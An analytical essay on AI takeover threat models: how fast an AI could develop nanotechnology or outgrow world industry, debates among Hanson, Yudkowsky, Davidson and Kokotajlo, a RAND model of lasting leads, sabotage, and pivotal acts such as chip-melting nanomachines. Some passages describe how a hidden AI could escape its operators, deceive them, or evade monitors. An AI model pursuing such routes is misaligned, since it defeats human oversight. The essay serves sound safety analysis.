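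Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI would need some experiments, and the dispute is about how long these would take. Critics argue that an AI relying on ordinary laboratories would have to work at the pace of the people who order parts, prepare samples and repair equipment. An automated laboratory would be faster, but people would have to build it first. One of the more optimistic participants in these debates thought this might take less than a year, or a couple of years at most, if the AIs had a whole country's cooperation. An AI working in secret would have far fewer people and laboratories available to it.

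Even on this optimistic view, building the first machine would take months or years. A week is plausible only if the AI needs very few rounds of testing and the necessary equipment already exists.

### Whether small quantities matter

A commercial laboratory delivers very little protein, so an AI could not order enough to compete with an army or an industry. The usual reply is that self-copying machines could start from a tiny amount, since a millionth of a gram of them would grow to a kilogram in about 30 doublings.

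The reply is sound once the machines can copy themselves where they can find materials and energy. Before that, quantity is a limit. A few crude machines that can't copy themselves can make only so much, and the AI has to order more whenever they wear out. It also needs enough of each product to test. The protein route would therefore depend on human suppliers until near the end of its development.

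### How soon

Forecasts of nanotechnology have a poor record. In 1995, Drexler roughly estimated that it would arrive in 2015, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed by 2010. Guesses from the early 2020s are much later. One researcher expected it to take at least 60 years at the current pace, if it ever happened. Another gave a middle estimate of 2110, assuming that the technology is possible at all. Both guesses depend heavily on how much of the research AIs will do.

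An AI far more capable than any human team might shorten development to a few years or less. But weaker AIs would probably exist first, and some critics of Yudkowsky's scenario think they would transform the world before nanotechnology arrived. If AIs as good as human experts can run laboratories and factories, they may have replaced most human workers before a superintelligence designs its first molecular machine. An AI might then gain control of the world's industry without nanotechnology.

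These weaker AIs could also bring nanotechnology closer by building the automated laboratories, measuring the reactions and collecting the missing data, which would leave a later superintelligence less to do. The final steps might then take only weeks, but they would follow years of preparation that many companies and governments could watch or copy.

The takeover story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book deliberately leaves out nanotechnology, because they think a superintelligence could win without such a large technological advantage. Someone who doubts the week-long protein route can therefore still agree with them about the danger, but would need another account of how an AI gains physical power.

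## Whether faster production gives one actor a lasting lead

Fast-growing factories give their owner power over others only if rivals can't get similar factories soon afterwards. By the head-start formula, a six-month head start matters enormously if machines double every week and very little if they double every year. But the formula assumes a fixed head start, and rivals could shorten it by copying or buying the technology, withholding parts the leader needs, or attacking.

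### The 2008 debate on manufacturing

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in a series of blog posts about whether one small group could use AI or nanotechnology to outgrow everyone else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the posts in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and reveals itself only when its costs are low enough to take over most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart saw earlier than almost anyone how computers could help people develop better computer tools faster. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key ideas aren't enough,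 because most tools also depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky drew a different lesson in *Total Nano Domination* (Yudkowsky, 2008), that a group's gains compound only through the things it makes for itself. Engelbart bought his chips from one company and his electricity from another, so he could improve neither. A molecular factory could take in atoms and sunlight, so nearly all of its production could compound without outside help. Yudkowsky guessed that the Soviet Union could not have conquered the world with a modern computer sent back to 1950, because making more of them takes an industry of chip factories, but that it might have with a nanofactory and a library of designs.

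Hanson had already objected to this kind of reasoning in *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 2001). He thinks futurists expect far too much of autarky, or economic self-sufficiency. People became rich through a worldwide division of labour, in which each place specialises and buys the rest from others. Small isolated groups are becoming more capable, but so are small groups that trade, which remain far ahead. At the time, manufacturing made up about 15% of the economy, and the machines and buildings it used made up about 5%. Nanotechnology by itself promised to make only that 5% cheap. Making the rest cheap would also require automatic quality control, waste handling and error correction, which would need much better AI than existed then. This last point is weaker against the claims considered here, because they already assume an AI that can run a factory.

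When Hanson reposted parts of the essay during the 2008 debate, he added that full automation wouldn't necessarily make production local, because each group could automate one stage and ship parts to the others. Yudkowsky replied that computers hadn't developed that way. Although sending data costs almost nothing, a typical computer did its own hard calculations instead of passing them to a distant specialised machine. He accepted that this didn't prove anything about factories.

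A few days later Hanson argued that larger plants can process bulk materials at a lower cost per unit, because a plant's capacity grows roughly with its volume while its cost grows with its surface area. A plant with eight times the capacity therefore costs about four times as much, which halves the cost per unit. Small local plants save on transport and can offer more variety, so neither size is always better. Hanson also noted that computing was becoming less local, and the growth of huge AI data centres has since strengthened his case.

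*Total Nano Domination* questions whether nanotechnology alone would let one group dominate. Yudkowsky imagines a hundred groups racing to build self-copying machines, with one succeeding a week before the rest. He cites a calculation by Freitas that some such machines could spread across the Earth in two days. But the winner would also need weapons, surveillance or some other means of governing, and each of these is a large design project that might take much longer than a week.

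Closure also increases gradually. A country might have machines that make 90% of their own parts, then 99%, while still buying one expensive chip. By the time it no longer needs to buy the chip, other countries may have machines almost as good, and they will still have nuclear missiles. Yudkowsky was therefore willing to believe that nanotechnology could arrive without giving anyone a sudden advantage.

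He worried more about what would happen if design became as fast as production. Suppose several countries already have nanotechnology, and one of them gets working uploads a day before the others. At 10,000 times human speed, the uploads do more than a year of research in the first hour, which they can use to make themselves faster. The one-day lead gives that country decades of design work, and its factories can build each new design immediately.

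### Why accelerating growth could widen a lead

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *The Industrial Explosion*, uses numerical estimates in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) to examine whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, leaving war aside.

In his simplest model, countries don't trade or copy each other, and each one's growth rate rises with its own output. Such a rise is plausible once an economy can manufacture its own workers. Two countries of different sizes follow the same upward curve, with the smaller one a fixed number of years behind. The head-start formula gives the ratio of their outputs, where the head start is that number of years and the doubling time is the leader's average over those years. For example, an economy 50% larger than another is about 14 years ahead if both grow at 3% a year,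 and it stays 50% larger as long as that rate holds. If growth later speeds up until output doubles every two years, the same 14 years contain seven doublings, so the leader is 128 times as large and produces more than 99% of the pair's output.

In this model, the leader needs only a larger economy at the start, not a secret technology. But the follower has to stay 14 years behind while the leader's economy doubles seven times, and the rest of Davidson's essay is about whether the follower would stay that far behind.

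Trade may keep faster production from giving one actor a lasting lead. If countries trade freely, their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other three quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He thinks a lead in AI might provide this, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would go from 25% to about 73%. The same rise would take China's share from 20% to 67%. But the comparison is weak, because Britain took four centuries and reached only 8% of world output.

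A bloc could reach half of world output more easily than a single country. On Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5%. They could in principle trade only with each other and leave everyone else behind, but losing any one member would take the bloc below half. Members would also have the same reason as Bostrom's conspirators to distrust each other, since some could later outgrow the rest.

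No country makes everything it needs, so a country that cut off trade would lose output. The United States, for example, would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chip-printing machines. Davidson supposes that a complete break might temporarily cut every country's output to a third. An economy that doubled every month would recover in about seven weeks, which he thinks might seem acceptable in exchange for dominance. If the economy doubled every year, recovery would take 19 months, a delay that a government would find much harder to defend.

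Davidson takes copying more seriously than any other objection. A leader has to discover each technology, while followers can learn from the leader's products, publications and former employees. Japan and China both grew much faster than the United States for decades by copying in this way. American AI companies would also want foreign customers, because most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States. An American AI might tell a German company how to build better robots in its existing plant. The robots would then be in Germany, where the government could tax them and engineers could study them.

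Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks a group of allies would be most likely to do this, by extending today's chip export controls. A small group that had seized power might also attempt it.

### How fast rivals could copy

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, thinks Davidson overestimates how much copying would help rivals catch up. People leak secrets, spy and take products apart at human speed. If the leader's AIs make technical progress a hundred times as fast as people do, they would make 25 years' worth of human progress in the three months a rival's engineers might need to copy a new product, so the copy would be obsolete before anyone could sell it.

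He also expects fewer leaks. If only AIs know a secret, there are no people to bribe or recruit, and he thinks a company could prevent its AIs from leaking much more easily than it could silence a whole industry of people. Designs made by a superintelligence might also be too hard for human engineers to understand.

Davidson replied that rivals would have AIs too, and that whatever speeds up design should also speed up copying, since copying is design with extra clues. The dispute then turned to how good the rivals' AIs would be. If progress followed the pace in *AI 2027*, the AIs of a project six months behind would still fall short of the best human researchers when the leader was already working at a hundred times normal speed. Davidson estimated that such a gap might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly. He agreed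 that this could make copying too slow.

But he expects the rapid improvement of AI software to level off eventually. The followers would then get AI about as good as the leader's within months. If factories were still going to grow for years after that, the followers could catch up. Kokotajlo thinks the software improvement and the factory growth would overlap, so that the leader would own more than half of the world's useful industry before its rivals' AIs became as good as its own.

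Which view is right depends largely on how quickly physical industry can double. If the leader's factories double once a year, they grow by only 19% during three months of copying, however good its new designs are. If they double every month, they grow eightfold, and if they double every week, about 8,000-fold. On Kokotajlo's argument, the leader therefore gets better products however fast its factories multiply, but it gets a much larger industry only if they multiply far faster than Binder's calculations suggest for ordinary industry. Kokotajlo puts the chance that superintelligent AIs could build nanotechnology or something similar in under three months at between 5% and 50%. Davidson agrees that it is above 5%.

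Better products might be enough to win a war. Kokotajlo argues that over the past century, a military with technology 20 years ahead of its enemy's has often had a decisive advantage, and that six months at a hundred times the normal pace would amount to 50 years of progress. He even suggests that a country as small as Israel could outgrow the world with such a lead. But in an example where Israel had 5% of the world's computing power and the United States had more than ten times as much, he conceded that the United States would catch up quickly. The lead would also amount to 50 years only if the military could build and test its designs as fast as its AIs produced them.

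Companies with scarce equipment could also demand a share of the gains. Davidson's example is again ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the most advanced chip-printing machines. If the leading AI company offered poor terms, ASML could wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thinks the leader could buy ASML, steal its data, or pay its suppliers to work for the leader instead. Davidson doubts that theft would work, because such companies already keep important data on offline machines and in employees' heads. Suppliers took years to make the equipment in ASML's factories, so replacing it would take many months even with excellent designs, and a six-month lead could disappear in that time.

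### RAND's model of a lasting lead

Economists usually expect technological leads to fade as others copy them. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, examines when a lead in AI would instead keep growing. It models a leading bloc and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it, including chips, data centres and energy. Some versions of the model also track other capital, such as factories.

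The model measures each gap as the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means that the blocs are equal. With plenty of hardware, and once the initial head start is over, the gap in quality (x) and the gap in use (z) change as follows:

dx/dt = λₓx + βz

dz/dt = ρx + λ_z z

The two λs describe what each gap does by itself. A negative λ means that the gap tends to close, for instance because the follower copies the leader. β measures how much AI improves through being used, and ρ how much better AI increases use. Even if both λs are negative, the gaps widen when

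βρ > λₓλ_z

In one of Sytsma's examples, both λs are −0.2 and both β and ρ are 0.9. The lead grows because βρ is 0.81, which is more than the product of the λs, 0.04, even though each gap would close without the other. If nothing else limited it, the ratio between the blocs would roughly square every year, so a leader 1.5 times ahead would be about 2.3 times ahead after one year, 5 times after two and 26 times after three. In another example, the λs are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The lead disappears because βρ is 0.005, which is less than the product of the λs, 0.0625.

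Sytsma identifies three mechanisms that can make a lead permanent:

- Intelligence explosion: better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, which makes λₓ positive.
- Development flywheel: wide use of AI produces experience that improves it, and better AI is used more widely.
- Hardware reinvestment: the leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres, which allow it to use more AI.

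He ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, choosing the parameters at random from wide ranges and giving the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In about 21% of the runs, conditions favoured the follower catching up. In another 28% they favoured a widening gap, but after 20 years the leader's income per person was on average only about 1.3 times the follower's. In the remaining 51%, the leader's income per person was at least a hundred times the follower's. Reaching a hundredfold gap took about ten years on average with an intelligence explosion, and longer without one.

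A longer head start made large gaps more common but didn't change how often the follower caught up. When investment responded quickly, increasing the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of cases with a hundredfold gap from 46% to 62%.

The 51% depends heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so it is not a forecast. He drew λₓ evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five runs in eight had an intelligence explosion by assumption. Those runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. There must have been about 1,500 other runs, and they produced the remaining 82, so the chance of a hundredfold gap without an intelligence explosion was around 5%. Hardware reinvestment produced 80 of those 82. The development flywheel alone produced only two, because growing use of AI usually ran into a shortage of hardware.

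The upper limit of 0.5 also depends on the assumption that the leader keeps a quarter of its gain in software speed after rivals copy it. Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about that assumption, so the model can't settle their dispute.

Sytsma also tested two policies a follower could adopt once the leader's income was five times its own. One, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to chips, supply chains and infrastructure. The other, "ecosystem containment", limits the leader's sales and influence in other countries. The table shows the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented at medium strength.

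| Policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 6% | 68% |
| Ecosystem containment | 0.6% | 15% |

In the intelligence-explosion runs, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if the follower began early, compared with 12% if it waited until the gap was fivefold. But early on, a follower might not know which mechanism it faced, and acting on a false alarm could start a trade war.

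The model makes several large simplifications. It assumes that AI can replace human workers in every task and that the AI's owners can control it. It leaves out alliances and changes in how institutions respond. It also assumes that the follower doesn't try harder to catch up as it falls further behind. Sytsma notes that if it did, the gap could stop growing at some very large but finite size. The model treats hardware as a single quantity, so it can't show whether mines, motors or chip plants would hold the leader back. Sytsma stresses that a decisive economic advantage doesn't mean the leader can compel others by force.

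### Deterrence and sabotage

Winter-Levy argued to Davidson that nuclear deterrence lets a country resist a much richer rival, and Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this. The usual reply is that an actor with an economy hundreds of times larger than its rivals' would eventually find a way to disarm them, perhaps with missile defences. If so, the rivals' most dangerous option is to act before the leader can disarm them.

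*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, argues that if a state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, rivals would sabotage its projects. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then attack power stations or data centres if that failed. The paper calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. Each state holds back because it expects its project to fail if it tries to win.

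Critics argue that threatening sabotage differs from nuclear deterrence because a nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, while sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. A state therefore needs to know how close its rival is, and progress in AI software is hard to observe. It could act too late to stop the rival, or start a war over a false alarm. There is also no obvious point at which to intervene, since a project can advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. An attack might also delay a rival by only a few months if its computers are spread over many protected sites.

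These objections apply differently to factories. A large building programme is less likely to take a rival by surprise than a software breakthrough, because it is easier to see. But a whole country's industry is a much larger target than a few data centres, and destroying it would mean full-scale war. Sabotage would probably have to focus on facilities that are hard to replace, such as chip plants or large power lines.

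The leader can also use sabotage. Kokotajlo expects a superintelligent AI with a six-month lead to use part of that time to slow its rivals through political manoeuvres or new weapons. For example, the leading company might persuade its government to merge all national AI projects under the company's management, arguing that this would speed up progress. Davidson thinks the strongest argument for a lasting lead is that a leader could block others for years, because companies such as ASML could then no longer wait for a second customer. But Kokotajlo's claim that a small country could outgrow the world assumes that nobody attacks it or imposes an effective blockade.

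### Which routes rivals could see

In 2008 Hanson pointed out that an AI would find it harder to build what it needed in secret if manufacturing depended on large, distant plants. Yudkowsky answered that a clever AI could invent a cover story or pay a bribe, and that laboratories already ordered proteins by post without raising alarm. Hanson replied that an AI would need extraordinary intelligence to turn a few proteins into an industry stronger than the rest of the world's. He was probably right that this step is the more doubtful one, because small orders are easy to hide and the development work after them is much harder.

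Having fewer plants can make secrets either harder or easier to keep. A government can watch three large shipyards more easily than 3,000 small ones, partly because large yards are easier to see from outside. But if a secret fleet needs a third of all shipbuilding capacity, its owner has to silence either one of the large yards or a thousand of the small ones, and the small yards involve more people who might talk.

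Rivals also need time to respond after they notice something. If they notice a growing stock of machines at one size, and it becomes dangerous at a larger size, then

warning time = log₂(dangerous size ÷ size when noticed) × doubling time

The sizes in the following table are only examples, and the power and heat figures come from the designs described earlier.

| Route | Size when noticed | Dangerous size | Doubling time | Warning time |
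|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary factories | 0.1% of rivals' industry | equal to rivals' industry | 1 year | 10 years |
| Binder's solar system | 1 gigawatt | 18 terawatts | 16 days | 7½ months |
| Slow molecular factories | 1 ton | 1,000 tons | 3 days | 1 month |
| Fast molecular factories | 1 ton | 1,000 tons | 1 hour | 10 hours |

In ten years, rivals could build their own factories, form alliances and debate their response. Most governments would struggle to respond within seven and a half months, but they could hardly miss the construction, since generating even one gigawatt takes 25 square kilometres of solar film. In ten hours, they would barely have time to confirm what was happening.

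A thousand tons of Drexler's factories would give off about 1.1 gigawatts of heat, slightly more than the power capacity of the largest AI data centre. Satellites might well detect that heat, but in this example the warning would come too late. The factories would still be far too small to outproduce the world, so they would be dangerous only if their owner had a design for something dangerous to make with them. Rivals could get a much longer warning from the years of research before the first machine, if they know what to look for and the work depends on many laboratories.

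High closure also helps in a blockade. Ordinary factories need ore, fuel and chips from many places, and rivals could cut off any of these supplies. A molecular factory that runs on common chemicals depends on few suppliers. But while its machines are still confined to a single small laboratory, one raid could end the project.

### States, companies and an AI acting alone

How much growth an actor needs depends on what it starts with. Davidson puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion and asks whether one AI company could overtake everyone else. If the company acquired $1 trillion of machines and had nine months before rivals matched its AI, it would have to double its stock of machines every month. The table compares that company with a country that produces a quarter of world output and with an AI that secretly controls a laboratory worth $10 million. The table assumes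 that the rest of the world doesn't grow.

| Actor | Doublings needed | Time if stock doubles yearly | Time if stock doubles monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with a quarter of world output | 1.6 | 19 months | 7 weeks |
| Company with $1 trillion | 8.6 | 8.6 years | 9 months |
| AI with $10 million | 25 | 25 years | 25 months |

A large country thus has by far the easiest task. It also has an army, and possibly nuclear weapons, to protect its factories while they multiply. Its weakness is coordination, because its companies want to sell abroad, its allies expect a share, and its voters may dislike a plan that makes them poorer for a time to get ahead of other democracies.

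A company can control its own sales much better, so less of its technology would leak. But it depends on a government that can tax it, break it up or take it over. That government would have strong security reasons to do so before the company became more powerful than the state. Davidson originally bet against a company reaching monthly doubling in time. He later decided to count the time from when AI software stops improving rapidly, which leaves longer to develop robots that copy themselves quickly. He now thinks the company's chances are better than he first thought, but he would still bet against it.

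An AI acting without its owners' knowledge starts with the smallest stock while depending on the most people. Unless it has escaped to computers it controls, its operators can switch it off, and it has to buy materials through people or companies that might report it. If it started from a small laboratory and its stock doubled yearly, it would have no realistic chance of outgrowing anyone. It would need a technology that doubles in days or hours, a way to take over machines that others have built, or a weapon that means it doesn't have to match the world's industry. It could also work openly for a company or government that believes it controls the AI, and so start with the larger stock in the first two rows of the table.

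## Whether a physical lead could serve as a pivotal act

A company whose factories outgrew everyone else's could still lose everything if someone elsewhere built a hostile superintelligence in a small data centre. The company's steel and solar panels would not stop it. A physical lead can therefore serve as a pivotal act, an action that decisively improves humanity's prospects, only if it also ends the danger from other AI projects and the AI that carries it out is limited enough for people to build safely.

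*AGI Ruin* (2022) is Yudkowsky's list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. He expects that two years after the leading project can build an AI able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do the same. He argues that if the leader makes its own AI safe by keeping it weak, that AI won't stop a less careful project from building a stronger one six months later.

The need for a pivotal act makes it harder to keep the AI limited. People could already carry out any act that didn't need powerful AI, so the AI has to do something its makers can't. Yudkowsky concludes that no AI is both too weak to be dangerous and strong enough to stop other AI projects. The builders would have to run a system capable of killing everyone and rely on its design to prevent that, as nuclear reactor operators rely on design to prevent a meltdown.

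### Disabling the world's AI chips

Yudkowsky's best-known example is a swarm of self-copying nanomachines that spread through the open air and melt the world's GPUs, the chips that run most AI, without damaging anything else. He used it in a 2021 conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and said he didn't plan to do it. He uses the example to indicate a level of power, and in *AGI Ruin* he calls it a mild overestimate of what it would take to prevent somebody else from destroying the world. He therefore judges methods for controlling AI by whether they would work on an AI that could do this.

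Yudkowsky also chose this example because he thinks every sufficient act is too extreme for mainstream politics, and when people object to this one, he can reply that he doesn't advocate it. The machines would have to search the whole surface of the Earth while avoiding people and vital equipment, which would be needlessly hard to make safe. He says he has an easier act in mind but has declined to name it, so nobody else can check what technology it needs or how long it would take.

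Critics suggested ways around the chip-melting machines. Ordinary processors can do much of the work of AI chips, and chip designers could learn which features the machines detect and design AI chips that lack those features. A defender answered that anyone who controlled the machines could counter each of these moves. In a stricter version of the example, the machines also prevent anyone from building new systems with more than one networked GPU, which would suspend AI development until somebody lifted the ban.

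The stop would therefore need continuous policing, and whoever did the policing would have a great deal of other power. One critic expected the nearest government to seize the team and its AI as soon as they acted. Yudkowsky replied that machines able to find and melt every GPU could probably melt other things too, or credibly threaten to. That ability comes close to a decisive strategic advantage. He also admitted that he couldn't see how anyone would realistically get into this position today, even if researchers had solved alignment.

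### Designing molecules without understanding minds

Nanotechnology appealed to Yudkowsky partly because an AI might be able to design it without knowing much about people. He told Ngo that engineering nanosystems was a lethally dangerous task to give a superintelligence, but less dangerous than writing AI code or modelling human psychology in great detail. An AI that understands its operators well can deceive them more easily, and one that understands AI design can more easily improve itself.

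Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI of this kind, which understands materials and machines extremely well but is allowed to model minds only in ways its makers have approved. The AI that uploads fifty researchers in Yudkowsky's earlier example has the same restriction. One possible design would detect when a problem was about to involve modelling a mind and switch to an approved model. In another, the AI can't improve itself, and human monitors approve each new subject it works on. The monitors would struggle to keep up if the AI asked to model a new aspect of human behaviour every second.

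The owners of an industrial build-up would find it harder to keep the AI ignorant of people. Davidson and Hadshar expect the build-up to begin with AIs directing human workers. Somebody also has to bargain with suppliers, buy land and persuade regulators. Human managers could do all this and leave only the engineering to the AI, but the pace of the build-up would then be limited by how fast people negotiate.

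Nobody has shown how to separate the two kinds of ability, and Yudkowsky doubts that they would separate by default. He compares separating them to building an AI that can drive red cars but not blue ones, when nearly everything it learns about red cars also applies to blue cars. He cites human evolution as evidence. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for chipping flint axes and outwitting each other, but the brains it produced could also build nuclear power stations. An AI with enough general ability to invent nanotechnology might likewise be able to think about its operators. Yudkowsky adds that an AI that spent even 1% of its time thinking about how to kill them would be lethal.

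Ngo asked how much reward such an AI would gain in training from modelling people, compared with getting better at nanotechnology. If it gained very little, training might never teach it much about them. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI might do the engineering using a vast number of shallow patterns and never learn enough to notice humans. He called this one of the more plausible miracles, but he didn't expect it.

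Whether a narrow AI could safely design nanotechnology depends largely on whether the task differs in kind from predicting how proteins fold. AlphaFold 2 predicts protein structures without any sign of scheming against its users. If designing nanotechnology were just a larger version of the same problem, Yudkowsky thinks a successor to AlphaFold might solve it just as safely. But developers can't let an AI fail a million times at building nanotechnology in order to train it. The AI would have to succeed far outside its training, and an AI that general would be harder to keep narrow. The lack of data on stiff molecular machines strengthens this argument.

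Drexler is more hopeful and has proposed training specialised problem solvers with the help of more general AI, then combining them into an engineering system that lacks the dangerous kinds of agency. Recent experience is mixed. GPT-6.2 can design binding proteins and also contains a great deal of knowledge about people. But RFdiffusion can design such proteins without that knowledge, so this early step doesn't seem to require it.

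A comment under Arbital's entry argues that if an AI is safe only as long as it never thinks about people, something is deeply wrong with it and it will probably cause trouble in another way. Yudkowsky would use the restriction partly as an alarm. If the AI began to reason about minds at all, the developers would know that their assumptions had failed and would abandon that line of research. He argues that interrupting each such thought and carrying on would be fatal, because one would eventually escape detection.

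### How the routes compare

| Route | How it could stop other AI projects | What the AI would need to know about people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary factories | Indirectly, by supplying defences or economic pressure | A great deal, unless people manage the build-up |
| Fast energy systems | Indirectly, in the same ways | Little for the design, but more to obtain land and consent |
| Weapons | By destroying or threatening data centres | How governments and armies would respond |
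| Nanotechnology | Possibly by disabling the chips themselves | Perhaps little for the design, but more for safe use |

Factories would probably grow too slowly to serve as a pivotal act. In 2021 Yudkowsky expected a period of three months to two years, at best, in which only a few projects would have AI with the full range of human abilities. Open models recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months, which suggests that the period could be short. An industry that doubles every year would only quadruple in two years. Binder's solar power system could grow about fiftyfold in three months, from one gigawatt to roughly 50, but the electricity wouldn't by itself stop other projects. It would help only if the leader could use it for some other act, for example by running more AIs.

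Weapons could stop some AI projects directly, but attacking a nuclear-armed state's data centres might start a war, and survivors could rebuild. Using a weapon that killed people indiscriminately would itself be a catastrophe. Threats would do less damage, but an AI that managed them would have to understand how its opponents think, which is the knowledge its makers would most want to keep from it.

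Nanotechnology has the most direct connection to the chips, but its safety advantage applies mainly to the design work, because machines that move among people and decide what to destroy have to recognise what matters to people. A first working unit is also a long way off. Some defenders of pivotal acts have suggested that humans might avoid the problem of controlling the AI by building nanofactories without advanced AI and using them for the act. But at the pace of human research, dangerous AI would probably arrive first.

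Drexler has suggested a more direct use for ordinary production that doesn't require attacking anyone. AIs that are good at engineering, planning and testing defences could help build a world that later, stronger AIs would find hard to attack. The defenders would move first, and could gather large physical resources in advance and limit what future adversaries obtained. Yudkowsky prefers the AI that thinks only about nanotechnology, because AIs that check each other for deception have to think about minds and deception. Another critic guessed that Drexler's specialised systems would take at least a hundred times the resources of a general AI, so less careful researchers would finish first. Drexler's plan would also be difficult wherever attack is cheaper than defence, as it currently is with drone swarms.

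### Critch's case against planning such acts

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that a plan to shut down other projects by force, through means such as hacking, tiny robots that destroy chips, media campaigns or threats, does harm long before anyone carries it out. A company with such a plan would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Other institutions would stop cooperating with it, and its own staff would trust each other less as the team grew. Once the team had a powerful technology, it would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could defend themselves.

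Critch also predicts that departing employees would tell rival companies about the plan. The rivals would fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they would race harder and take more risks. Critch gives no cases of this happening, but the prediction fits the general worry that states would sabotage a rival they expected to dominate them.

Critch agrees that AI could cause human extinction, and that some project will probably build an unsafe AI if the world lets them all continue. He denies that the first safe project must therefore destroy everyone else's hardware. On the way to such an AI, a company will probably develop other surprising abilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who didn't believe they were possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology. Critch does want humanity to have a way of disabling hardware in an emergency, such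 as an AI escaping onto the internet, but he objects to AI companies planning to build it.

Several commenters on Critch's post doubt that outside help will arrive. One pointed out that telling a worried group that this is the United Nations' job doesn't help if the group can't make the United Nations care. Another thought that a group with less political ability needs more technical ability. Elsewhere, a defender of pivotal acts partly agreed with Critch, saying that believing humanity needs such an act is different from recommending that AI companies attempt one. The defender thought these acts required very good judgement and that people racing to build AI had mostly shown bad judgement.

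Critch's follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), proposes that many people and institutions bring about the same change through many separate acts. This involves more coordination but less extreme risk. According to a commenter's summary under Critch's post, Yudkowsky answered that Critch's example, an "AI immune system", would still involve politically unacceptable steps. The commenter suggested that perhaps nobody could yet name a strategy with only acceptable steps.

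Other critics distrust dramatic action in general. One compared AI to a nuclear power station, where a heroic team of firefighters might occasionally save the plant, but most of the safety comes from many layers of protection that stop one failure from causing another. The critic also challenged supporters to name any pivotal acts in the past three billion years.

A defender replied that a general distrust of heroism can't settle a particular case, because a rule of thumb can't be used to tell whether a situation is an exception. Advanced AI has no close precedent, so the absence of earlier pivotal acts is weak evidence. The critic answered that heroic acts can work, but that most safety comes from other measures. The defender is right that a general distrust doesn't rule out any specific act, but it is a reason to ask for a detailed plan. Such a plan is hard to assess while Yudkowsky keeps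 his preferred act to himself.

### Limits of resources and time

Another critic, who has worked on hardware and software projects, argues that resources and time limit pivotal acts more than intelligence does. On those projects, thinking of a solution took less than 1% of the effort. The rest went into building it, discovering what was wrong and trying again. Chip-melting machines would need new power supplies, sensors and processors, and new equipment to make those parts.

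Standard electronic components took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive before the recent chip shortage, and some took more than a year during it. Making a complex chip takes another 14 to 24 weeks. A single order could therefore use up a three-month window, and the work would need enough money, staff and equipment to attract attention. Taking over existing factories wouldn't solve the problem, because even highly automated ones depend on people to supply materials, adjust machines and finish products.

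The act would also have to reach nearly every project. The critic compares it to Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges. Stuxnet probably took two states to create, and its makers knew exactly which equipment they were attacking, yet it destroyed perhaps only 10% of the centrifuges.

The critic accepts that a superintelligence could eventually take over the world, but argues that any AI, safe or hostile, would first have to build new machinery with existing factories and human help. This argument is convincing for an AI that appears suddenly in today's economy, but less so if weaker AIs have already built automated laboratories and factories.

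### How much time an act would buy

A temporary stop is useful only if somebody can finish the safety work before it ends. Two commenters disagreed about whether an attack that destroyed every chip factory in the world would leave humanity better off. One thought it would not, because people would rebuild the factories within a generation or find methods that worked on older chips. The other replied that if AI would otherwise kill everyone in six months to two years, even a ten-year delay would give researchers 5 to 20 times as much time.

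Better software shortens any stop that works by removing chips. Suppose a dangerous AI needs all the computing power in the world, and this requirement halves every H years. If a fraction s of the chips survives, the survivors become sufficient after

time bought = log₂(1/s) × H

If the number of chips needed to build the AI halved every year, a rate invented for illustration, destroying 90% of the world's chips would delay the AI by 3.3 years and destroying 99.9% would delay it by ten. Making new chips would shorten these delays, and slower research on fewer computers would lengthen them. But if one project could already build the AI with 1% of the world's original chips, an attack that left it with that many would cause no delay.

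One defender argued that even a short delay can be pivotal if it gives another plan time to succeed. For example, a six-year delay is enough if the other plan will succeed as long as humanity survives those six years. The defender still preferred acts that let people wait as long as necessary, because people often fail to finish something very new by the date they promised.

Stopping every rival might not remove the time pressure either, because some of it can come from inside the winning side. In one scenario, the United Nations Security Council authorises an AI that permanently shuts down all other projects. The people in charge must then quickly choose the goals of a much more powerful AI. One proposed goal has an unnoticed flaw. If its supporters win the political contest, people live long and happy lives, but humanity gradually dies out over a few dozen generations.

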